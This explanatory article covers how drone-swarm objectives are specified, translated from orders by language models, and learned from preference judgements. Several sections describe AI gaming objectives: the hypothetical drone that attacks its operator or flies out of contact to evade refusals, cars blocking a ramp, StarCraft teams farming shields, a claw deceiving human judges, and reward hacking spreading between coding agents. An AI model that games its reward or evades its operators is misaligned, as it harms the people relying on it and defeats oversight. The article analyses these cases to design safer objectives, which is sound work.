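When an operator changes the weights, the units also have to agree on the new ones. Suppose that, before weighting, following a buoy is worth 6 to drone 1 and 10 to drone 2, which is closer. The operator raises the weight on following buoys from 0.05 to 1.0, but drone 2 is out of contact with the operator and keeps the old weight. Drone 1 bids 6 and drone 2 bids 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Both drones agree that drone 1 has won, although drone 2 was the better choice.

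The drones could avoid this by attaching a version number to their weights and comparing only bids based on the same version. They would still need a rule for what to do until the update arrives. In Clark and colleagues' scenario, the operator sets this rule before the mission. If communication fails, a drone might carry out its last instruction and then patrol the area until it regains contact.

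## From an order to an objective

The operators in Clare's experiment chose among five priorities that researchers had already expressed as formulas. Most orders come in ordinary language, so someone has to translate them into a formula before a swarm can score a plan.

In military usage, "commander's intent" is what a commander wants an operation to achieve, as distinct from the instructions for achieving it. *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) defines "human control" as the means of achieving that intent. By this definition, an operator who gives every order still lacks control if the swarm works towards the wrong result.

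### One order, several formulas

Suppose four drones have two hours to carry out the order "search the valley and keep watch on the road". The valley is divided into 24 blocks, and each drone can search three blocks an hour, so the four can finish only if none of them watches the road.

A simple system objective is

score = value of the search + value of the road watch − cost of lost drones.

Each searched block is worth 1, and a full watch on the road is worth 12. But the order does not define a full watch. It could mean that a drone must keep the road in view the whole time, with each minute worth 0.1, or that a drone only has to look at the road once every half hour, with each half hour worth 3.

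| | Plan A: one drone stays over the road | Plan B: a drone makes a ten-minute pass every half hour | Plan C: all four drones search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks searched | 18 | 22 | 24 |
| Minutes with the road in view | 120 | 40 | 0 |
| Score if every minute of watching counts | 30 | 26 | 24 |
| Score if one look per half hour is enough | 30 | 34 | 24 |
| Score if one look is enough but only a complete search counts | 12 | 12 | 24 |

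The swarm chooses plan A under the first reading and plan B under the second, although the road has the same maximum value in both. Plan B leaves the road out of view for 20 minutes at a time, which hardly matters if the operator is worried about a landslide but could let a car come and go unseen.

The last row changes the value of a partial search. If the operator needs to confirm that the valley is empty before a dam releases water, searching 22 of the 24 blocks may be worth nothing. The best plan then ignores the road, even though checking it is half of the order. With another quarter of an hour, the drones could finish the search and still look at the road every half hour, so it matters whether the two-hour limit is firm.

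Now suppose a landowner forbids flights over one block. If only a complete search scores points, searching the other 23 blocks adds nothing to the drones' score, so they watch the road instead and collect the 12 points for that.

The order also leaves out acceptable losses. As in the earlier choice between two survey plans, someone has to decide how much surveyed ground would justify losing a drone. A designer who omits this term from the utility function gives the loss of a drone a weight of zero.

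The order also doesn't specify when to stop. If the drones are looking for a missing walker and find her after half an hour, every remaining block is still worth 1, so they keep searching. A human searcher would stay with her. A rule that ends the search at the first find would fix this when only one walker is missing, but with two missing it would end the search before the second is found.

### Five ways to command a swarm

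Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe five ways in which people can command a swarm. They differ in who has to fill such gaps.

| Kind of command | Example for the valley | Who settles the details |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level commands | "Photograph these 24 blocks, then circle above the bridge" | The operator, using terms that programmers have defined |
| Higher-level intent | "Find out whether anyone is still in the valley" | The swarm's software |
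| Behaviour selection | The operator picks "area search" from a menu | The designers who wrote the behaviour |
| Collaborative autonomy | The swarm proposes a plan, and the operator accepts it, rejects it or asks for more data | The software, subject to the operator's approval |
| Setting parameters | "Stay between the two ridges and return by four o'clock" | The operator sets the limits, but the task has to come from another command |

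Even simple commands depend on definitions. In one example, an operator tells a swarm to go to an area, look for red things and form a protective boundary around them. Programmers must first specify what counts as a red thing and as a protective boundary.

The analyst Andrew Ilachinski, quoted by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, says a language for such orders is difficult to design because it has to be mathematically precise enough to produce unambiguous behaviour, yet simple enough for an operator who may not know how to program. In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli considered it unreasonable to expect robots to carry out an order like "take that hill". Some projects were trying to get closer to that kind of order with commands such as "secure perimeter" for a fire scene, leaving the robots to work out together what that involved.

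Ekelhof and Persi Paoli point out that a swarm must also convey its understanding of the intent back to its supervisors. For plan B, an operator would learn more from the sentence "The road will be out of view for 20 minutes at a time" than from a list of weights.

### Whether measurable goals help

One response is to write better orders. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Conceptualising Agency in Swarms* offers four guidelines for a swarm's goals. A goal should be specific enough to have only one objective interpretation, be clearly individual or collective, include time requirements, and be measurable.

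For a surveillance swarm, a measurable goal would give the exact coordinates of the area and the type and quantity of information the drones should return. Without these details, the drones may survey too much or too little ground, or send back data that nobody can use. A longer article from the same centre, *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, illustrates the need for time requirements with two machines, one that returns data after 10 minutes and another that takes 30. In a safety-critical operation, the 20-minute difference could make the information unusable.

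The distinction between individual and collective goals matters when a drone fails. Suppose each drone in the valley has its own six blocks and one drone crashes halfway through the mission. Its last three blocks stay unsearched, even if the walker's car is parked beside them. If the 24 blocks are a collective goal, the other drones can search those three and skip three less promising ones, though the group still covers only 21 blocks in two hours.

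These guidelines would have exposed most of the gaps in the valley order before launch. They call for the operator to put a number on each gap but don't specify which number to use. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* describes people's goals as largely qualitative and machines' goals as necessarily quantitative. People set the overall goal, and developers translate it into functions for the machines to optimise. The article therefore calls the two sets of goals "aligned" rather than "shared".

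A measurable goal can also be a poor substitute for the real one. Suppose an operator looking for a lost walker asks for photographs of at least 21 of the 24 blocks. If three blocks are wooded and take longer to search, the drones save time by skipping them, although the walker may well be under the trees. If so, the swarm meets its goal without finding the walker.

The same article adds that success must be yes or no, because a military team needs to know whether it has finished. That standard is sensible for judging a mission afterwards but can be harmful as the objective during one. If a storm delays the drones so that they can reach only 20 blocks, a yes-or-no objective gives 20 blocks the same score as none. The swarm would do better with a score that rises with each block, while the operator uses the 21-block standard to decide whether to order another search.

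### The drone that attacked its operator

Points are perfectly measurable, but in a famous story from 2023 a drone pursued them by attacking its own operator. The story comes from a talk that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave in late May at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. The society's summary, quoted in Willison (2023), describes a simulated test in which a drone had to destroy missile sites and a human made the final decision on each attack. The drone had been trained to prefer destroying the sites, so it treated refusals as interference and attacked the operator. Silicon UK's *US Air Force Denies Simulated AI Drone ‘Attacked’ Operator* adds that refusals meant fewer points for the drone.

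No such test took place. An Air Force spokesperson called the scenario "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation" (Air Force Times, 2023). On 2 June the society added a correction saying that Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and that the thought experiment came from outside the military (reproduced in Full Fact, *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*). Hamilton still considered the scenario possible (Tuquero, 2023, *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*).

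The story is therefore not evidence that a drone has behaved this way or is likely to. It can still illustrate a flaw in an objective, as the example of a survey task shows.

Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each of ten sites it photographs, and the operator refuses permission for three. If the drone obeys, it scores 70. If it flies behind a ridge where the refusals cannot reach it, it can photograph all ten sites and score 95, after losing 5 points for the extra energy. The formula doesn't include permission, so the drone scores higher by evading the refusals than by obeying them.

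As with the bird reserve, a penalty for losing contact works only if it exceeds the drone's gain from losing it, which is 25 points here and grows with every refusal. The designer could instead award 10 points for every refused site, so that refusals don't lower the drone's score. But photographing a site uses energy, so the drone would score slightly more when the operator refused, which would reward it for provoking refusals.

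A constraint works better. If the drone may photograph a site only after it receives a "yes", it earns nothing by flying behind the ridge. Hamilton's story likewise rests on the assumption that the software treats silence as permission, because otherwise the drone would gain nothing by removing its operator.

Even this constraint leaves a weakness if the drone chooses which pictures the operator uses to decide. More approvals mean more points, so the drone would score higher by sending the pictures most likely to get a "yes".

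The options a machine can consider also affect whether it could find such a plan. Starling's planner compares lists of GPS signals, so it could not have chosen to interfere with its operators, whatever the score. The risk is greater for software that learns by trial and error or writes its own plans, because designers cannot list all its options in advance.

### Language models as translators

Verbruggen wrote in 2019 that machines could not understand the meaning of language, and that experts disagreed about whether machines would understand an operator's intent in the foreseeable future. Language models have since made it practical to turn ordinary speech into structured instructions, and the US military is paying companies to do this for groups of drones and other vehicles.

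In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* announced a competition with up to $100 million in awards. Competitors' software must turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into instructions for mixed fleets of uncrewed vehicles. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs one of the sponsoring groups, wants people to use plain language that conveys "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities".

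These four elements correspond closely to the parts of an objective. Effects become rewards, constraints become limits on the allowed plans, timing becomes deadlines, and priorities become weights. The order "Search the valley and keep watch on the road" contains only effects, so a translator would have to ask for the constraints, timing and priorities or make them up.

OpenAI is working with two of the companies selected for the competition, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). Two people familiar with the arrangement said OpenAI's technology would only translate a commander's speech into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. DroneDJ (2026) reports that others told Bloomberg it was critical to restrict generative AI to translation and keep people firmly involved,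 because language models are known to make errors and invent information.

But translation includes some of the most important decisions. In the valley, the swarm follows plan B if the language model translates "keep watch" as a look every half hour, and plan A if it translates it as constant watching. The model doesn't control the drones in either case, but a wrong translation gives the operator a plan worth 4 points less than the best available, by the operator's own standard.

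A translator could also confuse two roads, drop the second half of the order or add a deadline that nobody gave. Software can reject an instruction that is incomplete or refers to a place that is not on the map, and an operator who hears the order read back may notice the wrong road. But reading back "keep watch on the road" would not reveal which definition of watching the software had used.

Software can find such differences by translating the order in several reasonable ways, planning with each version, and asking the operator a question only when the plans differ. It would ask how long the road may go unwatched, because the answer decides between plans A and B. It would not need to ask whether the full watch is worth 12 points or 13, because both values lead to the same plan. An operator who cannot state a weight can often say which of two plans is better, and some methods learn the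 whole objective from such judgements.

Default answers may also reflect the intent of the system's designers rather than the commander's. Verbruggen compares two American missile-defence systems. Commanders of the Aegis naval system write a doctrine for each mission that limits how it may operate, while operators of the ground-based Patriot choose from preset modes. Some analysts therefore argue that Aegis captures the commander's intent, while Patriot captures that of its designers and testers. A translator that fills every gap with a default would resemble Patriot, even though the commander could speak to it freely.

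The competition has not yet produced public evidence of how often such translations are right. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that the contest was due to last six months. Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but the company withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). On 19 November the Department of War announced that the programme had advanced, but it gave no winners or error rates. It will publish the results when the challenge is complete, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

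### What people should have to approve

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Much of the debate concerns "meaningful human control", which could become a legal duty to keep people involved in selecting and engaging targets. Verbruggen reported in 2019 that the idea had fierce opponents and that its supporters disagreed about what it meant. According to a summary of a 2016 meeting, quoted by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, it was "unclear" how people could maintain such control over swarms of these weapons.

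Verbruggen includes unarmed swarms in the question because a reconnaissance swarm can supply the information behind a deadly attack or cause an accident itself. Views differ on at what point a person should decide.

Approving the objective before launch suits a swarm that will lose contact with its operators, and it lets people review the most important choices, which are in the objective. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams* recommends that people define goals before the operation, along with ways to monitor whether the machines achieve them. But a person can approve a formula without foreseeing what it will do. An operator might agree that only a complete search counts and not realise that the drones will then abandon the road. Seeing the resulting plan would help, but the plan can change after approval. When the landowner closed one block, the plan produced by the same formula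 changed from searching everything to searching nothing.

Requiring approval for each consequential act avoids this problem, because a person judges a particular action rather than a formula. In DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment programme, uncrewed vehicles recommended actions, and a supervisor could approve or reject them or tell the group to collect more data. The programme's manager compared the group to a basketball team, whose highly capable members share a plan, and did not consider it a swarm.

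Human approval becomes difficult with large numbers of machines. In DARPA's 2021 field experiment, one person controlled 174 vehicles. If each had asked for approval every half hour, the operator would have faced a request about every ten seconds. Verbruggen warns that even people with the final say may lose track of the situation or accept a machine's recommendation without examining it. Supervising many systems can also be boring, and in an emergency the operator needs time to work out what is happening.

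Limits on time and area need far less attention. When the US Air Force began testing a swarm of 103 small Perdix drones, planners asked for a flight plan for each one. The drones chose their own paths in flight, so the planners had to switch from "you need a flight plan" to "you need a box". Each drone can keep to its box and time limit without contacting anyone, as long as it knows where it is. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli note that jamming and false signals can disrupt satellite navigation, so in a conflict a drone may not know its position.

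A box also does little to control what the swarm does inside it. Plans A, B and C all stay within the valley and end after two hours, but one of them ignores the road. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli observe that such limits may not directly influence a swarm's behaviour. The limits are most useful where almost anything the swarm could do inside the box would be acceptable, as in a survey of empty farmland. In a town, people and vehicles may enter the area after the operator has set the limits.

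The Defense Innovation Unit's announcement sets a more demanding standard. Donovan said the human must always have a clear understanding of "what the system is doing and why". An approved objective helps the operator understand why the swarm is acting, but doesn't show its current plan. Approving individual actions shows the operator some of what the swarm is doing, though perhaps not why. A box doesn't show the operator what the swarm is doing or why.

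International law requires states to review new weapons during their development. Verbruggen argues for raising problems early because defence projects are hard to redirect once money and reputations depend on them. If a language model writes a new objective for each mission, reviewers cannot examine every objective in advance. They would have to test the model on many orders, including ambiguous ones, and check which questions it generates.

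A survey swarm could combine these approaches, with a fixed boundary, an objective that the operator approves together with sample plans, and a short list of actions that always need permission, such as descending close to a house. Someone still has to decide what distance counts as close, and whether a drone that gets no answer to a request should wait, move on or return to base.

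## Learning the objective from judgements of the whole group

Designers can have software learn an objective from judgements of a swarm's behaviour instead of writing one themselves. People, or a program that stands in for them, compare recordings of the whole group, and the software learns a reward function that fits their choices.

The judge assesses the group, but each unit needs a reward for its own actions. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) address this in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* with a method they call multi-agent reward prediction (MARP).

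### Five agents in an orchard

Caftory and colleagues tested MARP in the Harvest Game, a simulation in which five agents eat apples that regrow faster when other apples are nearby. When an agent eats the last apple in a patch, it gains one apple, but the group loses the apples that would have grown there. Agents can also tag each other, which removes the tagged agent from the game for a while. Each agent sees only a small area around itself.

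A program judged the episodes, which are complete games, by metrics that earlier researchers had defined. Each metric has gaps of its own.

| Metric | What raises it | A bad episode that would score well |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The group eats more apples per time step | One agent eats nearly all of them |
| Equality | The agents eat similar numbers of apples | Each agent eats a single apple |
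| Sustainability | The agents eat their apples later in the game, on average | Everyone waits, then strips the orchard at the end |
| Peace | The agents spend less time out of the game | The agents strip the orchard without tagging each other |

Training repeats these steps:

1. The agents play an episode, each acting on what it can see.
2. The program scores the episode with the chosen metric and adds it to a collection of up to 5,000.
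3. It draws pairs of episodes from the collection and marks the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred.
4. A neural network called the reward model takes one agent's view and action and predicts a reward. Training adjusts the network so that preferred episodes have higher total rewards. Pairs with a large gap in score count for more.
5. Each agent learns separately from the rewards that the model predicts for its own actions.

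All five agents share one reward model, which starts training after 50 episodes. The agents never see the metric itself.

### From a comparison to a reward

The reward model uses a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, to turn predicted rewards into the probability that a judge prefers episode X to episode Y:

P(X preferred) = exp(sₓ) / [exp(sₓ) + exp(sᵧ)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(sₓ − sᵧ))].

Here sₓ and sᵧ are the total predicted rewards for the two episodes, and exp(s) is e to the power s.

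Suppose two survey drones each take two photographs per episode. In episode X they photograph four different fields. In episode Y drone 2 follows drone 1 and photographs the same two fields.

| Predicted reward | Episode X | Episode Y |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 1, first photograph | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Drone 1, second photograph | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Drone 2, first photograph | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Drone 2, second photograph | 1.0 | 0.5 |
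| Total | 4.0 | 3.0 |

The difference is 1, so the model gives X a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73 percent. If the judge prefers X, training widens the difference. A difference of 2 would raise the probability to 88 percent, and a difference of 3 to 95 percent. If the judge prefers Y, training narrows the difference or reverses it. Adding 1 to all eight rewards would leave the probability at 73 percent, because the probability depends only on the difference.

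### One judgement, many possible divisions

The table attributes the wasted photographs to drone 2, but the judge said only that X was better. Other ways of dividing the rewards in episode Y fit that judgement equally well.

| Who loses the point in episode Y | Drone 1's total | Drone 2's total | Group total | What the drones may learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | Drone 2 goes to other fields |
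| Drone 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Drone 1 leaves when drone 2 arrives |
| Both equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | Both leave, and nobody photographs the field |

More comparisons help only if they include episodes in which the actions that might explain a judgement occur separately. If drone 1 always switches on a lamp when drone 2 follows it, the model may learn to penalise the lamp even if people object only to drone 2's behaviour. The problem grows with the size of the group and the length of the mission. For ten drones that make 100 decisions each, a single judgement has to cover 1,000 decisions.

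Caftory and colleagues tried two ways of using the judgements. Their joint-episode version adds up the rewards of all the agents before comparing two episodes, as in the drone example. Their local-trajectory version compares one agent's record from each episode and assumes that the agent from the better group behaved better. A greedy agent in a restrained group therefore gets credit for the others' restraint. Caftory and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the training signal noisy, though less so when all the agents behave alike.

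Difference rewards avoid the ambiguity by recalculating a known objective without one unit. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies this idea to teams of language models that answer questions. The software masks one agent's work in the record and checks whether the final answer is still correct. The share of agents that harmed their team's results fell from 5.48 to 4.40 percent. But this requires a program that can check every altered answer. For a group of ten drones, human judges would have to make ten extra judgements per episode about missions that never took place.

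Another option is to collect more detailed judgements. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same preference formula but assumes a separate preference for each agent. This helps assign credit to individual agents, but not to the specific actions each agent took.

### What MARP achieved

Caftory and colleagues compared MARP with agents that earned 1 point for each apple they ate themselves. When these agents trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, they stripped the orchard and never recovered, whatever settings the researchers tried. With an older algorithm, DQN, they eventually learned some restraint, but needed far more training. Both versions of MARP led to stable cooperation. The researchers plot their main results as averages over five runs but don't give exact totals.

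The joint-episode model also learned to predict a lower reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with four neighbours, although nobody had programmed it to protect isolated apples. A similar test of the local-trajectory model found no significant difference between the two, even though its agents cooperated about as well. Good group behaviour therefore does not prove that the model has divided the credit correctly.

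When efficiency was the only goal, equality fell steadily in the local-trajectory version. The researchers then had the program score episodes by efficiency multiplied by equality. Suppose the five agents eat 30, 10, 10, 10 and 0 apples in one episode and 10 each in another. The first episode has the higher total, 60 against 50, but its equality is 0.6 and the second's is 1, so their combined scores are 36 and 50. Agents trained on the combined goal at first overharvested even more, but ended with high equality. Each metric the researchers combined with efficiency improved without reducing efficiency.

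The comparison with PPO does not show how much of the improvement came from learning the reward, because each PPO agent learned from its own reward while MARP used judgements of the whole group. Agents trained on the group's total reward or on difference rewards would have been a closer comparison. Caftory and colleagues also suggest that MARP benefited from keeping old episodes, which included examples from before the orchard collapsed.

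The MARP paper describes the method as a proof of concept, tested in one game with identical agents. It offers no guarantee that the model divides credit correctly, and it warns that the model may miss brief or rare actions with large consequences. The judge was a program that applied, without error, a fixed metric that somebody had written as a formula, whereas people are inconsistent and may disagree. The experiment shows that software can turn a score for the group into useful rewards for its members, but it does not test whether the method can learn what people want.

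### People as judges

In *M3HF*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people watch videos of simulated cooks preparing salads together and comment at most five times during training. A language model assigned each comment to one or more cooks and turned it into an extra reward. For example, "I think the red chef needs to be responsible for getting the onion" became a reward for reducing the red chef's distance from the onion. The method can give less weight to unhelpful comments, and it outperformed the baselines.

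A comment like this is more informative than a preference between two videos, because it identifies both the chef and the task. But translating it into a reward can introduce a new flaw, since a chef that stood beside the onion without picking it up would earn the full extra reward. The original reward for preparing food is still in the formula and should discourage this, as long as the weight on the new term is not too large.

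People can also help when nobody knows in advance what a swarm might do. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (Mattson and Brown, 2023) used human feedback to learn which simulated swarm behaviours looked alike, so that a search program could look for different ones. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) extends the approach to swarms that mix different kinds of robot. It reports 23 distinct behaviours and an improvement of 38.8 percent over random search and 91.4 percent over a fully automatic method. The researchers were the judges, so the results do not show how well other people would judge. It is also easier to judge that two behaviours differ than to judge which one better serves a mission.

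Human judges can be fooled, too. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people compared videos of a robotic claw that was supposed to grasp an object. The claw learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues for depth. A person who judges a drone survey from a map of flight paths could make a similar mistake, because the map does not show whether the photographs were in focus.

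### Groups that raised the score and missed the goal

Groups can exploit a score written by hand as well as a learned one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) simulated cars joining a motorway from a ramp. One learned program drove the autonomous cars, and the other cars followed a model of human drivers. The goal was to keep journeys short, but the program was scored on average speed.

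Suppose nine cars are on the motorway and a tenth is on the ramp. If it merges, all ten slow to 20 metres per second. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine continue at 25, and the average speed of all ten is 9 × 25 / 10 = 22.5, so the score is higher even though the tenth car never arrives.

Small neural networks let the cars merge, but larger ones learned to stop them because that scored higher. One of the researchers labelled seven of 23 trained programs as problematic. When the score measured speed only near the merge, nine of 16 programs were labelled problematic. Pan and colleagues also tested three automatic detectors that compared a program's actions with those of a trusted one. Each detector did little better than guessing on at least one task.

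*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) measured the damage in the same traffic simulator. Its true score was the negative of the total journey time of all the cars, so scores closer to zero are better.

| What controlled the autonomous cars | True score, in thousands |
|---|---|
| A model of human driving | −2.28 |
| A program trained on average speed | −57.38 |
| A program trained on average speed, with a penalty for unusual situations and actions | −1.15 |
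| A program trained on the true score | −0.93 |

Training on average speed made the result about 25 times worse than ordinary driving. Faster traffic usually means shorter journeys, so average speed had looked like a reasonable measure. That relationship no longer held when cars stopped on the ramp indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do. Penalising such departures from ordinary driving removed most of the harm without changing the flawed score.

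One program controlled all the autonomous cars in these traffic tests, but machines that learn separately can also exploit a score together. Dharna and colleagues describe teams in the computer game StarCraft II in which each unit learned separately. The designers rewarded damage to an opponent's health or shields, and some opponents' shields grew back. Instead of winning, the teams learned to let the shields recover and then damage them again. If an opponent had 50 points each of health and shields, defeating it would earn 100, while draining its full shields five times would earn 250.

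In another StarCraft experiment, the teams ran out of the area where the learning software controlled them. The game's built-in program then took over and fought well, so the rewards kept rising. The researchers thought training was going as planned until they watched the games. These first-hand accounts show that such failures happen, but not how often.

An exploit that one agent discovers may also spread to others. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), language models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks passed this behaviour to other models through code and shared memory, even from weaker models to stronger ones. Swarms whose units share learned behaviour could be vulnerable in the same way.

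### Written and learned objectives compared

A written objective is easier to inspect than a learned one. An operator can read the formula for a flood survey and notice that it has no term for inhabited houses. A reward model like MARP's is a neural network, so people have to test it on chosen examples, as Caftory and colleagues did with the isolated apple. Such tests reveal only the flaws that somebody thinks to look for. Operators can also miss flaws when they read a formula, since "average speed" looks harmless but can lead cars to block the ramp.

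A compromise is to learn only the weights on a list of named features. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a program to do well under the worst set of weights still consistent with a flawed score. The worst-case weights show which features the program is most likely to sacrifice. The version built on named features did less well when the true reward depended on a feature missing from the list, so people still have to list every feature that matters.

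An operator can sometimes correct a written objective by changing a weight. In *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026) trained teams of up to ten simulated agents to predict safety separately from progress towards their targets. This lets an operator change the weight on safety without retraining the agents. With MARP, a new goal requires a new reward model, and the agents must then learn from its rewards.

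However, an operator can correct a learned objective without knowing what is wrong with it. Someone who sees drones skip the wooded part of a valley can mark that episode as worse, even if nobody knows how to write a term for searching under trees. MARP also compares new episodes throughout training, so if the agents find a way to raise their predicted rewards while lowering the metric, the next comparisons count against that behaviour. This protection ends with training and does not cover flaws in the metric itself.

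Neither kind of objective is reliable in unfamiliar conditions. A written formula still calculates the same quantity, but that quantity may no longer reflect what people want. A learned reward may change unpredictably, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that such rewards often fail outside the range of behaviour seen in training. For example, if judges have compared drone surveys only in calm weather, their choices don't show how much battery a drone should reserve for a strong headwind, so the model's prediction for that case is a guess.

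A penalty for unusual behaviour, like the one that kept the cars moving, would make the drones less likely to exploit such a guess. But it would also push them to fly in a storm much as they do on a calm day, which could be dangerous. The designer therefore needs a separate rule for conditions outside the training range, for example that the drones return to base or ask an operator to decide.
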